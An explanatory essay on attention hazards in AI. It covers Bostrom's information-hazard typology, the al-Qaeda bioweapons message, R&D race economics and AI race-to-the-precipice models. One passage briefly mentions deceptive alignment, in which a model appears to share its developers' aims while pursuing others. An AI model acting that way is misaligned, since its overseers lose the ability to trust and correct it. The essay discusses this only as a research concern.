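# Attention hazards in AI: can announcing a capability speed up rivals?

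## What is an attention hazard?

An attention hazard is a risk created by drawing notice to an idea or fact, even one that is already public. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm. In AI, the worry is that when a company announces that its system can do something new, competitors may put money and staff into the same line of work, even though nobody has told them how the company built the system. The field might then reach powerful, and possibly dangerous, AI sooner than it otherwise would have. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what competitors would have done without the announcement.

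### Bostrom's typology

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The paper leaves out false information because the harm it does is mostly obvious, as when a patient takes a carcinogenic drug believing it is safe. It provides a vocabulary for information hazards but doesn't measure how common or serious they are or compare them with the benefits of knowledge. Bostrom's draft of *Information Hazards* (2009) already proposed a taxonomy, so the vocabulary is older than the current AI industry.

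Bostrom sorts the hazards in two ways, by how the information travels and by what harm it does. He lists six modes of travel:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without detailed instructions. The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.
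- An attention hazard comes from pointing at ideas or data that people in some sense already know. A public debate about defending against viral weapons may suggest to an enemy that viruses are worth a look.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, often without noticing, as children copy delinquent friends.
- A signaling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person who performs it. Able researchers may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves.
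- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation. A vivid description of an event can set off reactions that a dry report of the same event would leave dormant.

### Why attention alone can help an adversary

Bostrom reasons about attention from the adversary's side. Someone who wants to do harm has to spend time and money finding out which of the countless possible methods would serve his purpose. Defenders do a similar search, often with more expertise, and talk in public about whatever frightens them most. An adversary who listens gets their results without doing the search himself.

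Suppose, for illustration, that an adversary has fifty options, only one of which would work, and can investigate only five. If he picks blindly, he has a one in ten chance of finding the right one. If the experts' visible worry narrows the field to ten options that include the right one, his chance rises to one in two, even though nobody has told him how to carry out any of them. If the experts are worrying about the wrong ten, his chance falls to zero and their talk protects everybody. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders are at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their findings may be to an enemy.

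Bostrom also rejects the common excuse that an idea is already in the public domain, because further discussion can still make it more salient. Trying to conceal an idea can draw attention too, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect in science, where a loud public quarrel over whether researchers should have released a finding also publicizes the finding.

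Publicity helps some audiences more than others. Lewis and colleagues point out that a few highly sophisticated adversaries probably know the easily discovered facts already, or will soon work them out, so sharing those facts widely helps them little. Many unsophisticated adversaries might never have discovered them alone. If this carries over from biology to AI, announcements should have the least effect on the leading companies, whose researchers follow one another's work closely, and more effect on investors, governments and newcomers.

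### The al-Qaeda message

In at least one case, an adversary described the mechanism himself. On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, sent a message about biological weapons to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee. Despite the danger of these weapons, Zawahiri wrote, the group became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern about how easily someone could produce them. He and Atif started a chemical and biological weapons program the following month, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The message was among the documents on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said the computers came from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

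Pita and Gunaratna suggest that this enemy may have been William Cohen, the US secretary of defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound package of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

The message is unusually good evidence because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and named the cause unprompted, but it is still one man's account. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee for such weapons, and Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. It is more plausible that American warnings steered this existing interest toward germs,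 since they can hardly have created it. Lewis and colleagues go further than the evidence warrants when they write that US concern over bioterrorism prompted the program.

Tenet's explanation involves two kinds of information. Warnings on television revealed to al-Qaeda what Americans feared, while the Tokyo attack showed that a private group could make and use a chemical weapon.

Either way, the program failed. American attention may have changed what al-Qaeda tried to do, but it did not give the group the skill to do it. The program's first scientist, the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax or the vaccines, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the October 2001 invasion forced al-Qaeda out.

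Lewis and colleagues give a second example. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful. It then developed its own and used them in the Second World War.

### Is "this AI system works" an attention hazard?

Bostrom's term "attention hazard" fits machine learning only in part. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) applies the term to the field, and its running example is voice cloning, software that imitates a particular person's speech. Publicity about voice cloning may reach fraudsters who had never realized that it could help them. But the paper separates the attention of adversaries from what it calls the "convincibility" of those with resources, which helps show where the term stops fitting. A scammer who understands how voice cloning could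 be used may still have to persuade a superior that it works well enough to justify the cost.

The same distinction applies to rival AI developers, with a research team in place of the scammer and a company's board in place of the superior. It depends on what the rival believed before the announcement. If a laboratory has long expected an approach to work but has its people busy elsewhere, it learns almost nothing from a competitor's success but moves the approach up its list of priorities. The announcement is then an attention hazard in Bostrom's strict sense. If the laboratory knows the approach just as well but considers it a dead end, the announcement gives it a proof of feasibility, meaning evidence that something can be done, without an account of how. Bostrom classes this kind of evidence as an idea hazard, remarking that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear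 bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will set out to replicate it and succeed.

Attention hazards and proofs of feasibility call for different precautions. Repetition can renew attention, so a tenth headline may move managers who ignored the first nine. A proof of feasibility has most of its effect the first time, because a laboratory that has accepted it learns little from hearing it again. Publishing quietly, in a technical paper with no press campaign, therefore offers some protection against an attention hazard. It offers much less against a proof of feasibility, because a rival company needs only one careful reader to learn that the capability is possible. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend caution with the media as a remedy for attention hazards, but they recognize that the publicity that alerts fraudsters may also be needed to get telephone companies to build defenses against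 them.

Real announcements usually mix the two kinds of news. A capability announcement is a public statement or demonstration of what an AI system can do, with or without its methods. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for example, OpenAI presented new results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra, and added that the computation needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its existing service. Rivals therefore learned roughly how much the work would cost, as well as that it was possible.

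The same announcement can show one audience that a capability is feasible while only reminding another of what it already knew. In September 2026, when OpenAI released the model, *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in AI-driven mathematics. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model the following month. Anthropic and Google almost certainly did not need those papers to know that AI could do research mathematics, though the scale may have surprised them. An investor or a ministry that does not follow the field may have learned this only that week.

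### What kind of harm?

Attention and ideas belong to Bostrom's account of how information travels. His sorting by effect contributes two further categories that fit AI announcements.

A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor will gain strength from information and so weaken one's own position. A company that loses its lead by announcing a breakthrough has suffered this harm, though the public may have lost nothing and customers may even gain from the competition. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field of knowledge will lead to capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of any particular rivalry. Bostrom allows that risks from AI can be classed as development hazards, like those of any other dangerous technology. The two harms have to be established separately. Safety researchers who object to announcements are mostly concerned with development hazards,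 whereas a company's own reasons for secrecy have more to do with competitiveness.

The two can still be connected, and Bostrom gives a military example. Suppose a country is far ahead of its enemies in weapons technology. Its secrets may leak faster as its lead grows, and perhaps it cannot keep more than about one generation of weapons secret at a time. Faster research would then not lengthen its lead, but would bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom suggests that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The argument holds only if secrets leak in this way, and Bostrom does not estimate how fast military secrets leak. Whether AI capabilities leak similarly is a factual question that his typology cannot answer.

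### Three claims inside the worry

In discussions of AI, a timeline is the time until a developer, or the whole field, reaches a given level of capability. An event shortens timelines if it makes that level arrive sooner. The scaling hypothesis is the view that known kinds of neural network, the trainable programs behind current AI, become much more capable mainly when developers make them larger and train them with more data and computation. If it is right, a rival who hears of a success may already know most of the method and lack only the confidence to fund it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 made this possibility vivid in 2020.

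The worry depends on three claims all being true: that an announcement redirects rivals' effort, that the redirected effort makes them succeed sooner, and that their earlier success makes the outcome more dangerous. If each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34 percent.

Redirected effort is the easiest of these to observe, since it should show up in budgets, hiring and canceled projects. Zawahiri's message is evidence of this kind of effect. But the effect is not automatic, even when a capability is public and alarming. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions on video in real time. Three years after it appeared, nobody had turned it into a product that people could easily use.

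Showing that an announcement made a rival succeed sooner is harder, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the announcement. If the rival was going to start the same project a month later anyway, the news moved its start forward by a month at most. If a shortage of chips or skilled people is holding the rival back, starting earlier may help very little. The project may also fail. Al-Qaeda took up biological weapons but never obtained a usable one. An announcement could even slow a rival down by leading it to abandon a better approach.

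Even if an announcement helps rivals succeed sooner, the result may not be more dangerous, since some kinds of progress may be safer than others. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues this for language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. With better agents, developers can reach any given level of AI capability using weaker individual models, joined by interfaces that humans designed. This makes it easier for people to tell what the system is doing and why. The paper also argues that deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, is less likely in such systems. Someone could accept all of this and still object to announcements that hurry rivals into training ever larger single models, because the argument supports a particular route to advanced AI and gives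 no general reason to want rivals to succeed sooner.

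## How could the news that something works help a rival who is not told how?

A company that learns that a competitor has succeeded, but not how, still has to do the research itself. The news can help by raising the company's estimate of its own chance of success, shortening the list of approaches it has to try, making a budget easier to approve, attracting staff and investors, or making the company afraid of falling behind. It can also discourage the company, since a competitor that has already succeeded may leave less to gain. Economists have studied both effects for decades, mostly in industries other than AI.

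### A better estimate of the odds

Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $1 billion if it succeeds. A rival that puts the chance of success at 5 percent expects a return of $50 million, half the cost, and declines. Then a competitor shows that it can be done. The rival raises its estimate to 90 percent, leaving a 10 percent chance that its own people cannot repeat the result. It now expects a return of $900 million and invests.

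How much time the rival gains depends on what it would have done without the news. If the project's cost halves every year, it will fall to $50 million after one year. The project then breaks even at odds of 5 percent, so the rival would have started at that point anyway, and the news has brought its start forward by about a year. A rival that first put the odds at 20 percent expected to get back $200 million for its $100 million, so it had already invested and the news saves it no time.

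These figures are for a company that starts as soon as it expects a project to be profitable, but a company that expects costs to fall may prefer to wait. Suppose each year of delay shrinks the prize by a tenth. At odds of 20 percent, the expected profit is $100 million if the company starts at once and $137 million if it waits two years (a fifth of $810 million, less a cost of $25 million). At 90 percent, it should start at once and expect $800 million, because waiting even one year would reduce that to $760 million. News that raises the odds from 20 to 90 percent therefore makes this rival start two years sooner, even though the project was already worth doing at the lower odds.

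A company's estimate can also fall a long way while it is doing the research. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, give the formula. If a company believes with probability α that an approach can work, and each attempt at a workable approach succeeds with probability p, one failed attempt lowers its belief to

α(1 − p) / (1 − α + α(1 − p)).

The news helps most when a company has tried hard and begun to doubt that the capability is possible. Suppose the company starts out 90 percent confident, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding if the capability is possible. After twenty failures, its confidence falls to about 52 percent, and news of a single success by anybody raises it to 100. If each attempt has only a one in a hundred chance, the company is still 88 percent confident after twenty failures, because it didn't expect to succeed so soon.

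In Malueg and Tsutsui's (1997) model, from *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, firms that go without success become more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may leave the race. So news of a success may keep a discouraged rival going as well as persuade a new one to start.

A leader has a reason to keep quiet about a success if the news would help its rival. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms that do not know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that solves it early discloses the solution to collect a reward, although its rival can then use the solution too. A firm that solves it later says nothing, hoping that its rival will soon quit. Disclosure in this model includes the method, but a firm that could announce only its success would still have this motive for silence, because the rival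 would learn that the stage is possible and have a reason to continue.

### Fewer approaches to try

A rival can know that a problem has a solution without knowing where to look. Suppose a rival has ten equally likely approaches, exactly one of which works, and tests them one at a time, taking six months for each. On average, it needs 5.5 tests, or 33 months, to find the right one. If a competitor's demonstration reveals which approach worked, the rival needs six months. If the demonstration reveals only that one of the ten works, the expected search is still 33 months.

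Many announcements probably fall between the two. A system's price, its speed and the kinds of mistakes it makes may each rule out some explanations of how it works. A hint that leaves three candidates reduces the average search to 12 months. A rival with enough people and computers to test all ten approaches at once needs six months whatever it hears, though learning the right approach would cut its costs by nine-tenths.

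A dispute in mathematics in September 2026 was largely about this difference. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether a smooth flow can break down under them was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, produced by an internal system, that it can. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on September 1, after OpenAI researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that it tried the system on all the open prize problems and a few others, and that the proof arrived about 88 hours after it launched the first agents. OpenAI also attributes the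 attempt to a sudden improvement in its own model.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, gives a different account. He had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. According to Scientific American, he says OpenAI already had a team on the problem and, after learning of the pair's work, concentrated on "forcing", an often-ignored part of the official problem that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. If he is right, OpenAI learned something about where to look, whereas by its own account it learned only that prize problems were now within reach and had enough computing power to try all of them.

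### Budgets, staff and investors

A competitor's demonstration can help a research team win over its board, because board members who cannot judge the technical case can still see the result. Approving the project also carries less personal risk, since nobody can call it impossible. A member who refuses may have to explain why the competitor has the capability and the company does not. A demonstration can help a ministry asking for public money in a similar way.

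Boards also tend to require a minimum return above break-even, called a hurdle rate, before they will invest. If the board in the first example wants an expected return of three times the cost, the project needs odds of 30 percent at today's price instead of 10. The rival with an estimate of 20 percent, which would have invested under the break-even rule, has to wait about seven months for the cost to fall to $67 million. If news raises its estimate to 90 percent, it can invest immediately.

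Poorer companies may therefore respond more strongly than richer ones. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) predicts this for drug companies, which can learn from one another's clinical trials. Companies short of money usually require a higher expected return before they invest and cannot spread their risks over many projects, so knowing the odds matters more to them. But a better estimate of the odds will not enable a company to invest if it cannot raise the money.

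A startup that proposes to build something nobody has built must persuade investors that it is possible and that the startup can do it. After a competitor announces that it has succeeded, the startup only has to persuade them of the second. Recruitment also becomes easier, because a researcher who joins a project known to be feasible runs less risk of wasting several years. But the company that made the announcement gains too, and the best candidates may prefer to join the team that has already succeeded. An announcement could therefore bring more people into a field while leaving a particular rival worse off.

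A well-documented rush of this kind took place in physics. In September 1986 J. Georg Bednorz and K. Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich research laboratory published a paper on ceramics that seemed to be superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance, at 35 kelvin. Physicists had thought this impossible at such a high temperature. Yet the paper was cited only once by the end of the year and five times in the next two months, according to The Scientist's *Early Citations Mark 1987 Nobel* (1987). In March it was cited 29 times, and the number kept climbing. Hundreds of scientists rushed into the subject after a conference in New York where another team presented materials that superconducted at around 90 kelvin, according to Dosis and Muthoo.

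For several months the discovery was public, but few people appeared to act on it. Citations overstate the delay somewhat, because a physicist who began working on the discovery in November would not have had a paper out by December. Bednorz and Müller had also disclosed the material, so the episode shows how quickly researchers can take up a result once they believe it, but not how quickly they would have done so if the two had kept the recipe secret.

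### Fear of falling behind

The mechanisms so far work through the chance of success or through the people and money available. Fear works by increasing how much a rival expects to lose by waiting. The rival with odds of 20 percent, for example, preferred to wait two years for costs to fall. If a competitor's announcement convinces it that a year's delay would now halve the prize, it should start at once even if its estimate of the odds has not changed, because waiting a year would reduce its expected profit from $100 million to $50 million.

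Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this for AI. A laboratory finds evidence that its system has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning proves that the danger is real but does not disclose any method or how advanced the laboratory's research is. A competitor then decides whether to keep to its planned schedule or invest earlier. The confirmed danger is a reason to go slowly, since the competitor would also suffer from an accident. However, dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the laboratory may be ahead, which makes investing early more valuable in the model.

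In Ding's example, the competitor gains from speeding up only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced exceeds 60 percent. Of the laboratories with a dangerous finding, 70 percent are advanced, but these have more to lose from being chased, so they issue warnings less often. In one version, 18 percent of the advanced laboratories with such a finding issue a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. Allowing for this, the competitor lowers its estimate to exactly 60 percent, the break-even point, and speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so the 61 percent is not a forecast. The example shows that a competitor can learn about a laboratory's progress from a statement on another subject, and that it should learn less from a voluntary statement than from a compulsory one.

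Ding assumes that the competitor still has a real chance to catch up with the laboratory, which is why evidence of progress would encourage it. Ding acknowledges in a footnote that if the laboratory's lead were insurmountable, the same evidence would discourage the competitor.

### The discouragement effect

Suppose, in the first example, that the leader's success reduces what a follower can win from $1 billion to $100 million, because the leader has taken most of the customers. Even with a 90 percent chance of success, the follower's expected winnings are $90 million, less than the $100 million it would have to spend, so it stays out.

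The news makes a project more attractive if it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it shrinks the prize. For the rival that began at 5 percent, the chance has risen eighteenfold and the prize has shrunk tenfold, so the project looks better than before, though still not good enough. A rival that began at 50 percent sees its chance less than double, so losing half of the prize would lower its expected return from $500 million to $450 million. News of a success should therefore encourage the doubters most, while rivals that already believed in the approach mainly learn that they are behind.

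The leader's success discourages the follower less when costs are falling. If the project's cost halves every year, it drops below $90 million in less than two months, and the follower enters. To keep the follower out for three and a half years, the leader's success would have to cut the prize to about $10 million.

Early theoretical work on patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention, found that a rival's lead can discourage followers. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, but if one gets far enough ahead, the others drop out. A follower has more reason to continue if the research has several distinct steps, because it may overtake the leader at a later one. The same is true if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can then catch up before the leader responds.

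People in a laboratory experiment behaved in a similar way. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports on races between randomly paired players. They put in the most effort when tied, less when leading, and the least when behind. The players had complete information, so followers could not learn from the leader's progress that the goal was easier than they had thought. The experiment therefore measures how falling behind discourages players when they get no encouraging news about feasibility.

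Even then, a rival that is behind is not always discouraged. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that in earlier models a firm's past research did not affect how it behaved during the race. When he lets firms build up knowledge as they go, the firm that is behind works to catch up under some conditions.

If news of progress can scare rivals off, a leader may want to spread it. In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek finds that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if its rival has not revealed one and research is costly. The second condition makes sense because a rival that pays almost nothing to stay in the race has little reason to leave.

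### Choi's model of a rival's success

The economist Jay Pil Choi modeled the encouraging and discouraging effects together in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991). In his model, firms compete in a race that includes an intermediate discovery. They do not know the hazard rate, which is the rate at which research produces a success and is higher for easier projects. When one firm makes the intermediate discovery, its rival is less likely to win because it is now behind. But the rival also has reason to think that the project is easier than it had thought, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" The rival's response depends on which effect is larger.

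News that a rival has succeeded can greatly shorten the time a firm expects to need for the same discovery. Suppose a discovery is equally likely to be easy, taking one year on average, or hard, taking ten. A firm that has not started expects to need 5.5 years. It then learns that another firm made the discovery within six months of starting. That would happen about 39 percent of the time if the discovery were easy and 5 percent of the time if it were hard, so the chance that it is easy rises from 50 percent to 89 percent. The firm that has not started now expects to need two years, although it has learned nothing about the method.

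If the other firm had needed ten years, its success would suggest that the discovery was hard, and the first firm would expect to need nearly ten years itself. But an announcement may leave out how long the work took and what it cost, and a rival that sees only the finished result cannot tell how hard the discovery was.

In Choi's model, as Song and Zhao note, a firm cannot conceal its success. Later economists changed this assumption. In *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, Jansen (1999) finds that a firm wants rivals to know about its success if the news would mainly discourage them, but prefers secrecy if it would mainly make them optimistic. Jansen adds that announcing a success can be difficult because a firm often cannot prove it has made a discovery without revealing what the discovery is.

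That obstacle is much lower in AI, because anyone can check what a system produces without seeing how its developer built it. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in a form that a computer can verify, so mathematicians at other companies could confirm the result knowing very little about the model behind it. AI developers can therefore show rivals convincingly that something is possible without revealing the method, which the inventor of a new material or engine would find harder.

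### When does encouragement win?

Dosis and Muthoo model a race in which two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to finish takes everything. Once one firm completes the research stage, both know that the approach works. The firm left behind then quits if the product is worth relatively little, but stays in and works at full intensity if it is worth enough.

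Their equations can be used to estimate how large a prize makes the work worthwhile. If each period of work has a one in ten chance of completing a stage, a firm with no competitors that is certain the approach works needs a prize of at least 20 times the cost of one period's work. A firm one stage behind a competitor needs about 33 times that cost. The competitor's lead therefore discourages the follower, but a large prize easily outweighs this effect. A firm with no competitors that saw only a one in five chance that the approach was workable would need 60 times the cost. Such a firm could find the race more attractive after a competitor's success than it had found the same project with no competitor. If AI developers believe that the prize is enormous, this model predicts that a leader's success will keep them in the race.

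Dosis and Muthoo also let firms stop and start again. Choi's formal model rules this out, but he wrote that firms might each prefer to let others go first and then enter if the others did well, and that a firm that had dropped out might return after its competitor made the intermediate discovery. A waiting company is especially sensitive to announcements because it already plans to act if it hears that a rival has succeeded. But if every firm waits, nobody produces the first success.

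### Evidence from drug companies

The best tests come from the pharmaceutical industry, where companies work on many separate projects and their clinical trials are often public. Zhang's *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) examines how companies respond when a competitor discloses starting an early trial in the same area of medicine. Companies invested less in the area when the competitor was strong there and more when the competitor was weak. This fits Choi's reasoning. A strong competitor is hard to beat, and its progress doesn't mean that others could do the same. If a weak competitor gets that far, the problem is probably not so hard.

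In an earlier version of the study, Zhang found that disclosures deterred companies more in areas where a high proportion of trials succeed. This would make sense if good news about feasibility matters less to companies that already expect to succeed. She also found that disclosures encouraged companies more in markets that a few large companies dominate.

If these results held for AI, a surprising success by a small laboratory would encourage imitators more than the same success by the market leader. But the comparison is imperfect because a drug company deterred from one disease can turn to another, whereas a developer of general-purpose AI may have no comparable alternative. The start of a drug trial is also much weaker evidence that an approach works than a working AI system is, since most drugs that enter trials fail.

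Failures provide a cleaner test of whether companies learn from one another. When a competitor abandons a drug, the remaining companies have more to gain, so competition alone should encourage them to continue. But *Trials and Terminations* finds that companies became more than twice as likely to end their own projects after a competitor failed in the same market with the same technology. What they learned about the technology clearly outweighed the larger potential gain. This doesn't show that learning also outweighs competition when the news is good, but it does show that companies act on what a competitor's result implies about their own chances.

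A company that acts on news of a rival's work may not benefit from it. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of more than 9,000 projects at the 15 largest drug companies over 17 years. Information from a competitor's project made a company more likely to take a drug into clinical trials, even when the competitor had not yet completed phase II, the stage that usually gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works. But the projects that companies chose on such early information were no more likely to win approval. The researchers conclude that companies can overestimate the importance of what they learn from rivals.

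## Does knowing what rivals can do make a race more dangerous?

Whether rivals' earlier success makes the outcome worse depends on how much safety work developers have done by the time somebody builds a dangerous system, and on how much risk they accept to build it first.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect harm. Developers can use each generation of AI systems to help with safety research. If they replace each generation twice as quickly, they have half as long to use it, so they reach each level of capability having done less safety work. This reasoning applies when the most advanced developers speed up. An announcement that helps only a follower doesn't reduce the leader's time for safety work unless the leader hurries in response.

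A faster follower can still do harm by shrinking the lead. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers an AI that works but needs six more months of effort to make it controllable. A leader that is nine months ahead can do this work and still finish first. If its announcement speeds up the follower by four months, the lead falls to five months, and a leader that completes the six months of safety work may lose to a less careful rival. A leader with a two-year head start could lose the same four months and still have enough time for the safety work.

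An announcement also tells competitors where they stand. That may change how many precautions they take, even if nobody's research goes any faster.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

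Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a higher µ makes capability count for more compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which matters a great deal when µ is 1 and much less when µ is 10.

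The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
- If everyone knows every capability, the winner chooses s = ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead over the second-best team.

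Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

The first formula balances a team's gain from lowering its safety against its loss. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is about εse/µ. But the team wins one time in n, and when it does, the chance of disaster is higher by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

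The third formula comes from the second team's temptation to undercut the leader. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must choose a level more than ∆ lower to win, so winning is worth slightly less than s − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = ∆/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

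### A worked example with two teams

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, A sees that its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. But if B's capability is 0.3, A's lead is 1.2, so publishing the capabilities lets A take full precautions and reduces the chance of disaster from 25 percent to zero.

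Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when each team knows only its own and 42 percent when both are public. The harm from discovering a close rival outweighs the benefit from discovering a distant one. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| µ | Enmity e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
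|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states without qualification that danger increases with what the teams know, but the first row is an exception, and the paper acknowledges such cases. When ability counts for little and enmity is moderate, public capabilities are safer than private ones. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, even the strongest possible team accepts a one in three chance of disaster if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it does know, it takes full precautions whenever its lead is at least 0.5. At this level of enmity, private capabilities are safer once µ exceeds about 1.67.

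Secrecy compares best with openness when capability matters a lot, meaning when µ is large. If capabilities are private, the risk is high only when the winner is weak, which means both teams must be weak, whereas if they are public, the teams only need to be close in capability for the risk to be high. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

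Later work sometimes leaves out the exception. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the model for the claim that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Feasibility and new entrants

In most rows of the table, risk increases most when teams learn their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues compare the situation before teams learn this to AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there. On this reading, a proof of feasibility could be dangerous even if it doesn't show who is ahead, because it ends ignorance that had kept the risk lower.

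The comparison is loose, though, because in the model one team's capability reveals nothing about another's, whereas a proof of feasibility shows every team that the task is easier than it had feared. The model therefore cannot be used to quantify the danger from such a proof.

The model is more useful for judging what happens if an announcement attracts new competitors. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, if all capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 12 to 27 percent, because the top two are more likely to be close. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. At lower values of µ, extra teams increase the risk in both cases.

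### When luck also decides the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their competitors are two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety level. The first state's chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

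The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 a coin toss decides the winner, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one. Suppose two states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52.5 percent if m = 1, but to 73 percent if m = 10.

Whether disclosure makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. In a race that depends heavily on luck, states that discover they are level have little to gain by cutting corners, and states that discover they are far apart can still relax, so disclosure mostly helps. In a decisive race, states that discover they are level become reckless.

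Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and new fields, and high near the end of a race or when a technology extends an existing one. If the scaling hypothesis is right, developers can roughly predict the gains from more computing power, which suggests a decisive race. An announcement may also change how decisive competitors believe the race is. A company that learns that an approach works reliably has more reason to think extra effort will win the race, and so more reason to sacrifice safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could increase the danger in this way.

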